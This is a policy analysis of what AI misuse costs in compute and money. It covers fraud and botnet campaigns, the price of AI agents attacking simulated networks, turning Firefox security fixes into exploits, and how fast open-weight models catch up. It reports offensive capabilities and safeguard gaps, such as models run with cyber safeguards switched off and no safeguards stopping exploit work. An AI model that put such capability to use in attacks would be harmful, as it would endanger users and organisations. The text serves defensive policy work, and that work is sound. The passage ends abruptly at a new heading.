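A cloud provider might also record when a customer's chips are busy, how much memory they use and what type of work they do. These measurements could separate some of the workloads above. Training an advertising model involves a backward pass that writing emails does not, and memory use roughly indicates a model's size. A live phone conversation produces short bursts of activity, whereas a botnet can work steadily for days.

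Such signals identify the type of job, but many harmful jobs have a legitimate counterpart of the same type. A fraud script and a sales script of the same length can come from the same model, using the same memory and about 2N operations per token whatever the content. The people using the scripts may also make their calls at the same time of day. An automated fraud call likewise resembles an automated customer-service call. If two jobs produce the same measurements, no rule based on those measurements can separate them.

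The text of a conversation can reveal misuse that measurements such as token counts cannot. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026) describes an analysis of 200 session logs from Gemini CLI, a Google tool for working with AI through typed commands. The logs showed a hacker planning a cryptocurrency phone scam against elderly people in the United States and Canada.

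Links between accounts can also reveal misuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm, including scams and influence operations.

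These reports describe only the misuse that somebody noticed, so they can't show how much the companies missed or how many innocent users they flagged. Content can also be ambiguous. Puri points out that a phone scam script may sound much like ordinary telemarketing, so a filter that looks for toxic language could miss it. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company sees the text or the account.

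### Can a limit at least reduce the scale of misuse?

A regulator may not need to identify misusers if a limit on everyone keeps each campaign small. Puri accepts part of this objection, since some harms, such as mass surveillance, grow with compute. But he argues that for other harms, scale is a poor guide to impact.

A limit of 10^4 TFLOP per user per month would cut the number of 75-token posts a botnet could write with a 7-billion-parameter model from 65,000 to about 9,500. The operator could raise that to 33,000 by switching to a 2-billion-parameter model, or write more by using several accounts. The limit would also severely restrict ordinary users, because a company with 1,000 employees would use up its monthly allowance by screening one day's email.

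Fraud by email shows why a smaller campaign may do almost as much harm. The same limit would allow about 2,400 emails of 300 tokens instead of 10,000. Suppose each email independently has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading an employee to make a large payment. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^(number of emails)

The criminals' chance of getting at least one payment is almost 100% with 10,000 emails and 91% with 2,400. The limit removes about three-quarters of the emails, but the criminals are still very likely to be paid, and a single payment may be enough if it is large.

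Phone fraud is different because each call targets another victim, so the harm grows roughly with the number of calls. A limit could help in principle, but calls take very little compute. If a call has 20 replies of 20 tokens each, 10^4 TFLOP is enough for about 170 to 1,600 calls a month. The number depends on which Whisper model transcribes the victim's words, and it ignores the compute for producing speech.

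Puri's examples are the Brexit botnet and the design of a deadly pathogen. He describes the botnet as modest in size but "thought to have influenced a major geopolitical event". This is weak evidence that small-scale misuse can do great harm, because the number of posts doesn't show that they changed anyone's vote. If they had little effect, the botnet's harm was small too. The pathogen is a clearer example, since one successful design could cause a catastrophe however little compute it took, although the attacker would also need a laboratory to make the pathogen.

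Limits on resources other than compute may restrict scale more effectively. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), concludes that controlling what turns AI models into harms matters more in the long run than controlling the models. The Brexit botnet averaged only five posts per account, so a social media platform could have kept it small by making fake accounts hard to create, without knowing what compute it used.

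## What does it cost to run an AI-driven cyberattack?

None of the four campaigns that Puri simulated involved breaking into a computer. Breaking in takes more compute than writing posts or emails, because the model has to work as an agent that issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, possibly for hours. It can still be cheap. Testers have run AI agents against simulated company networks for between about $1 and $85 an attempt, and have turned security fixes for a web browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Despite these low prices, the open-weight models behind the strongest results are far too large to run on a home computer.

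AI models can find some vulnerabilities, or flaws in software, for a few cents. Building an exploit, a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability, usually costs much more.

### Attempts on a simulated network

The most detailed figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with known weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and takes control of the rest in 32 steps. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours, and later raised this to 20.

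AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Using 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the agent. The best single run reached step 22. An expert would take about 6 hours to reach that point and 14 to finish the attack, so most of the difficult work remained. On a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models averaged fewer than two steps.

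Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget:

steps completed ≈ a + b × log(tokens)

The constants a and b differ between models. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of steps, so each further step costs more than the last. AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI policy, puts the price of a full attempt at about £65 and notes that no public model had completed the attack.

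That changed in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations. AISI found that it finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the industrial range in 3 of 10.

These successes took a large budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have missed the ability altogether. AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled human would take:

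tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

Using 30 million tokens for a 20-hour attack works out to 1.5 million per hour of expert work. If k is 1, a 40-hour attack would need 60 million. AISI's own rounded examples rise more steeply than the formula suggests, from millions of tokens for an hour's work to billions for a week's, so the formula is a poor guide to how many tokens much longer attacks would need.

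Newer models also benefit more from a large token budget. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of expert work to 14. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes earlier tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, in which a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

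### The price of an attempt and the price of a success

Failed attempts cost money too. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on those tests, proposes a measure that includes them:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If an attempt costs $10 and works one time in five, a success costs $50 on average. The cost per success is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because almost every attempt fails. It can rise again when the budget is very large, because the agent keeps using tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

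The distinction matters for the best-known price comparison, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It compares the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. The table gives the price of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range.

| Model | Weights | Price of the run | Average per million tokens |
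|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | $0.85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | About $46 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.012 |

None of these models is shown finishing The Last Ones, so the table gives the price of an attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, by far the cheapest, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for cyberattacks.

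AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which makes the comparison more informative. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

In ability, the open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with no security training and others for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found those two models similar. On The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to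 ten months. (Other measures of this lag come in the next section.)

AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies, so the real costs may have been different. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges, and it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also did not adapt its setup to the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

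### Networks with better defences

By December 2026, an open-weight model could sometimes break into a simulated network with basic protections. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

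One of the ranges was a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. Kimi succeeded there in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). A difference of one success is too small to show that either model is better. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. If that figure leaves out the failed runs, and they cost the same, each success cost about $140 ($42 ÷ 0.3).

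Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary OpenAI customers would not have had the same access.

Evidence from real attacks is thinner. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This case shows that attackers use such tools, but a fair estimate of their costs would also have to include failed attacks that nobody noticed.

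### Turning published fixes into exploits

Software companies sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the fix to identify the flaw. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight successor to GLM-5.2, could do this without help.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of the Firefox browser came out, and up to 48 hours to produce an exploit. A successful exploit let a web page read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work.

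The $1,000 does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including a realistic test environment and preliminary trials. That is about $17,000 or more for each of the six exploits. An attacker might not need to repeat all that research, but one starting from nothing would probably spend more than $1,000 on the first exploit. Later exploits would cost less because the attacker could reuse the setup.

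The price also depends on the target. About $100,000 of similar work on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. Even in Firefox, the attacks on the most recent versions relied on both the vulnerability revealed by the fix and a second, unpublished one. Ament and colleagues reported the second one to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October, so later versions may be harder to attack.

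Closed models could do similar work earlier. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. That lower success rate doesn't show that it is worse than GLM-5.3, which scored six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch AI counted whole browser versions, for which one usable fix may be enough. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) also concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the analysis, but Epoch AI's results support it on this point.

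The average price is lower across a larger set of targets. The *ExploitGym* benchmark (2026) tests whether AI agents can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. With standard defences disabled and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Turning the defences on cut success rates substantially, though not to zero.

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports costs on the same benchmark for a system that runs open-weight agents in parallel. The benchmark has 869 cases, so the cost per success is the average cost per case × 869 ÷ the number of successes:

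- GLM-5.2 produced 79 exploits at $4.80 per case, or about $53 per success.
- GLM-5.3 produced 157 at $20.91 per case, or about $116 per success.
- GPT-5.5 produced 129 at $35.43 per case, or about $239 per success.

GLM-5.2 has the lowest cost per success, but it solved only half as many cases as GLM-5.3, and probably the easier ones. An attacker who needs to get into one particular system can't rely on this average cost. The comparison with GPT-5.5 also reflects the parallel system, not just the models.

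### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, it argued that the model was too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit vulnerabilities. If small, cheap models could already do the same work, the restriction would achieve little. AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security analysis, tested some such models on the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised.

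Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested recognised the best-known example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest had only 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied much more on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. One open-weight model explained it fully, another came close, and one classified the code as secure.

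Critics replied that AISLE had given the models the relevant code. Fort's team had isolated the faulty function and explained how it fitted into the larger system, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the flaw among many files, which is much harder. Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show that open models can discover the flaw and build a working exploit on their own. The models described how an attack might work, but nobody tested whether their ideas would succeed.

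Another critic, Chase Brower, found that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability after the flaw was fixed. Fort then gave six models both versions of the function, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the corrected version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120B judged both versions correctly every time. Much of the models' apparent skill may therefore have been a tendency to call any suspicious-looking code dangerous.

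A later test by AISLE addresses part of this criticism. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that gives a model each file in turn, then has it review its own findings. The team ran it on the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, mainly using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of possible flaws. The team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising, with help from AI coding assistants, and found that some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team was still investigating another that was about 26 years old.

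The team also retested the known FreeBSD flaw using the whole 1,653-line file instead of the isolated function. Across six models, the program found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm on the corrected code in one of 18. It gave far fewer false alarms than in the first experiment but missed the flaw more often, though this comparison is rough because the two experiments used partly different models.

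All of this cost less than $100 in model fees, including a scan of OpenBSD. That figure excludes the cost of the skilled people who wrote the program and checked its findings. The program reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had discovered earlier with its full system. Fort did not test whether small models could turn any of their discoveries into exploits.

AISLE has a commercial interest in concluding that the surrounding system matters more than the model, because it sells such a system. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports AISLE's claim that its product outperformed Mythos in several tests. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells the expensive models. The experiments support a narrower claim than either company's marketing: small models can find some real flaws cheaply if skilled people organise the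 search. AISLE has not shown that small models can replace Mythos Preview for building exploits.

Semgrep, another security vendor, later found that cheap models can miss many flaws. In its *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 2 cents for each real flaw it found but found only 6.7% of the real flaws, while Claude Opus 5 cost 44 cents per flaw and found 58.8%. An attacker may need only one flaw, so the cheaper model could be enough for an attack, but it would be a poor choice for a defender who wants to fix every flaw.

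### Why a low price does not mean small hardware

Someone who pays $42 for a run on Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly uses a small share of a very large computer. To run the model privately, they would need enough memory for all its parameters. The next table compares the memory each model needs, assuming 4 bits per parameter, with the 32 GB on a high-end gaming card.

| Open-weight model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 32 GB cards needed |
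|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 10 GB | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 60 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 47 |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the sizes of the two GLM models, and Kimi's size comes from Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The table counts only the memory for the parameters. A model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and five cards would leave none for GLM-5.3 Flash to use for this.

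GLM-5.3 Flash needs more than a typical home computer but less than a data centre. An Apple M2 Ultra with 192 GB of memory, the desktop processor in Puri's study, could hold it in memory. *a year to fix security*, a post on a personal blog, estimates that suitable hardware would cost $5,000 to $15,000. A criminal group or a determined individual could afford that, but the same money would pay for 100 to 300 runs at GLM-5.2's hosted price of $46 per run. The main reason to buy the hardware would be to avoid oversight by a hosting company.

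However, Epoch AI built its Firefox exploits with the full GLM-5.3, which needs more than twice as much memory as the Flash version that the $5,000 machine runs. Its experiment therefore does not show that an attacker could produce the $1,000 exploit on that machine.

### How much compute an attempt uses

GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters. If the computer processes every token in a 100-million-token run afresh, the total is:

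100 million × 2 × 40 billion = 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or 8 million TFLOP

This estimate is probably too high, because an agent normally rereads the record of its earlier work at every step, and the computer can store and reuse much of that calculation. The prices suggest that this happened in AISI's tests. Fort lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so 100 million tokens would cost at least $500. AISI's figure was about $85, which would buy at most 17 million tokens at full price. If GLM-5.3 also had to process only 17 million tokens afresh, the run would take about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Both estimates leave out the compute used for attention.

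Even the higher estimate is less than a millionth of the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic here. A V100 working at full speed in 32-bit arithmetic could do the calculations in one to seven days, if it had enough memory for the model.

But the run takes about 20 to 120 times as much compute as the Brexit-sized botnet. It would exceed a limit of 10^6 TFLOP, while every fraud and disinformation campaign in the previous section fell below it. A compute limit could therefore make this kind of attack easier to detect than a botnet, but it would also flag programmers whose coding agents process as many tokens.

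The Firefox exploits probably took more compute. If GLM-5.3's tokens cost the same on average as GLM-5.2's in AISI's test, $1,000 would pay for about 2.2 billion tokens, which would take up to 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP to process. Finishing within 48 hours would require about 1,000 TFLOP/s, the full speed of roughly 70 V100s, or 12 if the computer could reuse five-sixths of the work. An attacker with one slow machine might eventually produce the same exploit, but the update could reach users first.

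### Which cyber tasks are cheap?

The table below gives the price, compute and hardware for four tasks. The first row assumes a prompt and answer totalling 5,000 tokens. The second assumes ten tokens per line of code and covers GPT-OSS-20B reading the FreeBSD core once, although AISLE used a hosted model for the actual scan.

| Task | Price | Compute | Memory for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code | Less than a cent | About 40 TFLOP | 10 GB |
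| Scanning the FreeBSD core for possible flaws | Less than $100, plus expert review | About 540,000 TFLOP per reading | 10 GB with GPT-OSS-20B |
| Taking over a small, protected network | $42 to $140 per success | Probably millions of TFLOP | 1,500 GB |
| Building a Firefox exploit from a published fix | About $1,000, plus preparation | Up to 170 million TFLOP | 377 GB |

Recognising a flaw costs little and takes so little compute that a gaming graphics card is enough. Scanning a large body of code also costs little and can be done with a small model, but somebody has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. Taking over a network and building a browser exploit both cost far less than hiring an expert for the same number of hours, but the open-weight models that succeeded need hundreds of gigabytes of memory or more.

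Puri's argument concerns models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. These experiments support only the claim that models of that size can find vulnerabilities. An attacker who wants AI to carry out the rest of the attack still needs a hosted service or access to a much larger machine.

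## How soon does a new capability become cheap to run?

In 2026, open-weight models have matched the leading closed models after about two to seven months. Models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were six to twelve months behind when last measured, in August 2025. Most of these figures come from general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they may not hold for a dangerous skill such as building a browser exploit.

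### Why access spreads while the leaders stay ahead

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, summarises a working paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. These gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to create each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability each year, so the biggest spenders' capabilities also improve.

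A small example shows why both happen at once. Suppose efficiency improves fourfold every year. A large developer spends $160 million on each training run and a small one spends $10 million. Capability Y takes four times as much compute as capability X, and Z takes four times as much as Y.

| Time | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z | Large developer's best | Small developer's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
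| Start | $160 million | $640 million | $2,560 million | X | None of them |
| After 1 year | $40 million | $160 million | $640 million | Y | None of them |
| After 2 years | $10 million | $40 million | $160 million | Z | X |

The small developer reaches X after two years, but by then the large one has Z. If both budgets stay the same and both developers benefit equally from new techniques, the lag stays constant:

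lag in years = log(large budget ÷ small budget) ÷ log(yearly gain) = log 16 ÷ log 4 = 2

With a tenfold yearly gain, the lag would be about 1.2 years. But if the large developer doubled its spending every year, the lag in the fourfold case would grow by six months each year. Heim and Pilz note that the biggest spenders have raised their budgets much faster than others and can keep their best techniques secret.

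Other developers catch up more easily when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives the leading developer almost no advantage. Some kinds of misuse, such as email fraud, may be similar, since the email only has to be believable.

The formula also assumes that everyone has to train their own model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people need only enough hardware to run it.

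### What is getting cheaper

Puri measured how small an open-weight model can be and still reach a given score. He took results for over 5,000 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For each date, he found the models that had passed a given average and recorded their 25th-percentile size (a quarter of them were that size or smaller). For an average score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

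A reduction of that kind greatly lowers the hardware requirements. At 4 bits per parameter, going from 70 billion to 7 billion parameters cuts the memory needed from 35 GB to 3.5 GB. The example desktop from the first section could then write about 14 tokens per second instead of 1.4.

However, Puri's figure is older than his paper's date of January 2026 suggests. Epoch AI reports that the leaderboard ended in February 2025, so his "past year" must have finished by about then. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%. The 25th percentile also depends on which models people upload. If hundreds of users publish adapted copies of one good small model, the percentile falls even though nobody has made a smaller model that passes.

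The price of a result depends on both the model's size and how many tokens it uses. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Some of this fall came from competition between providers and from cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both influences by using only open-weight models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left a reduction of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

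The average combines very different rates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering, the benchmark closest to hacking of those studied, there were only 21 price records, too few to establish that the price fell at all.

The Firefox exploits described in the previous section cost about $1,000 each. If that price fell five- to tenfold in a year, an exploit would cost $100 to $200. At the fastest and slowest rates of price decline that Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA Diamond, it would cost about $30 and $590, respectively.

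New capabilities tend to be expensive at first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on newly released models stayed level or rose, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Other models later reach the same score more cheaply.

Training costs have fallen too. Heim and Pilz report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. They also report that the compute needed halved every nine months and the compute a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, which together imply a similar fall of about 3.6-fold a year.

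Epoch AI has published estimates of the compute used to train language models, alongside their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 142.0. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek R1 scored 142.2 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth as much. This compares two developers and does not establish a yearly rate. DeepSeek's total would also leave out any compute that other companies had used for models whose outputs R1 learned from.

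### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measured the capability lag by taking the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. This test is generous because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag was six months.

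*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different combined index and measures the lag from the first public closed model with at least the same score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

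In Raschka's figures for earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so the gap did not narrow steadily.

For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. Barry's measurement came before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's later tests about five months after Anthropic released that model.

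These lags apply to open-weight models of any size, including those, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, that are far too large for a home computer.

### How long before a model fits on one gaming card?

In August 2025, Epoch AI studied models that could run on Nvidia's best gaming card of the time, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It estimated that the card could hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, slightly more than Puri's limit for low-compute models. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between them:

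| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, a ranking based on users' votes | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Just over seven months later, in July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%. By then the leading model, Grok 4, had reached 87%.

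The estimate of 40 billion parameters assumes that the model works with about 8,000 tokens of text at a time. Longer texts take up more of the card's memory, and Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output. At that length, the same method gives room on the card for only about 25 billion parameters. This matters for hacking agents, which have to keep track of many earlier commands and results.

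Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research up to the end of October 2026, includes nothing on consumer hardware newer than the August 2025 figure. Epoch AI's May 2026 data allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier. The difference is within the margin of error, so a lag of around ten months is plausible, although by the stricter test Qwen had still not caught up with o3.

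That check involves only one small model, and the hosted version may perform better than a copy compressed to fit on a gaming graphics card. The check suggests that the 6-to-12-month range was still reasonable in early 2026, but it doesn't cover the rest of the year.

### Do these lags apply to dangerous skills?

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to have scores inflated this way, and reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, since users' questions are harder to prepare for. However, LM Arena measures users' preferences, not models' skill.

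The choice of benchmark can also distort a trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. If every new model scores nearly 100% on an old test, the gap on that test disappears, even though the leaders may still be far ahead on harder work.

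The lag varies between skills even when the tests are good. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at understanding photos of furniture assembly, compared with four months on its general index. A small model might therefore match an older frontier model on science questions but still be unable to carry out a long attack. But in the experiments described earlier, small models could already write political messages about as persuasively as larger ones, so some kinds of misuse may already need little compute.

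Lags also depend on how many tokens each model may use. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking ability by how long the tasks would take a human. Open models were 5.7 months behind the leading models, which were doubling the length of task they could manage every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. But one closed model, GPT-5.3 Codex, went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million. If open models benefit similarly, an attacker could make up for the lag by paying for more tokens.

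The true lag may also be longer than Raschka and Epoch AI measured. They can count only from the date when a model's scores became available, and a company may have had the same ability months earlier in an unreleased model.

### How a capability spreads

A capability spreads most simply when the company that developed it publishes the model's weights. Someone could also steal them. More often, another developer trains a model with similar abilities, using newer methods and learning from what the first company has shown to be possible. Epoch AI attributes the short lag before similar capabilities run on consumer hardware partly to open-weight developers increasing their training compute about as fast as closed ones, and partly to better graphics cards and distillation.

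Distillation means collecting a stronger model's answers to many questions and training a second model to produce similar ones. If the answers include worked reasoning, the second model can learn the steps without discovering them through lengthy trial and error. A company may distil its own large model to make a cheaper version, or collect answers from a competitor's service.

In January 2025, DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 62% on its high setting four months earlier. In this case, the capability became available on a single gaming card at about the same time as it appeared in large open-weight models.

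On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models without permission, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones.

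It is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from training on answers collected in bulk from US models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Blocking bulk collection could lengthen the lag if the official is right, but would make less difference if the developers' own research matters more.

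### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time defenders have between the first sight of a dangerous capability and its wide availability:

preparation window = date of wide availability − date when defenders learn of the capability

The time defenders have to prepare can differ from the capability lag. Suppose an open-weight model gains an ability five months after a closed model does. If the closed model's developer waits two months before telling anyone, defenders have only three months. They can also have less time if attackers find a way to misuse the closed model itself before any open-weight model catches up.

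Heim and Pilz call a similar interval the "critical period" and recommend that leading developers share information with governments so that defenders can use it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that a capability's cost falls so quickly that trying to prevent its spread indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls. Instead, she says, governments should treat the first appearance of a capability as a warning and use the time before it spreads to strengthen society's defences.

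Heim and Pilz agree that societies need to prepare, but they put more weight on delay. They think restricting some people's access to compute may be justified to buy time, particularly when defence is inherently difficult. Their position differs most from Toner's on harms for which no adequate defence could be ready before the capability spreads. Toner's approach works best where defenders can act within months, for example by fixing software.

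Even then, a few months may not give defenders enough time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap in cyber ability between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI notes that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

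### A dated example: from Claude Mythos Preview to a gaming card

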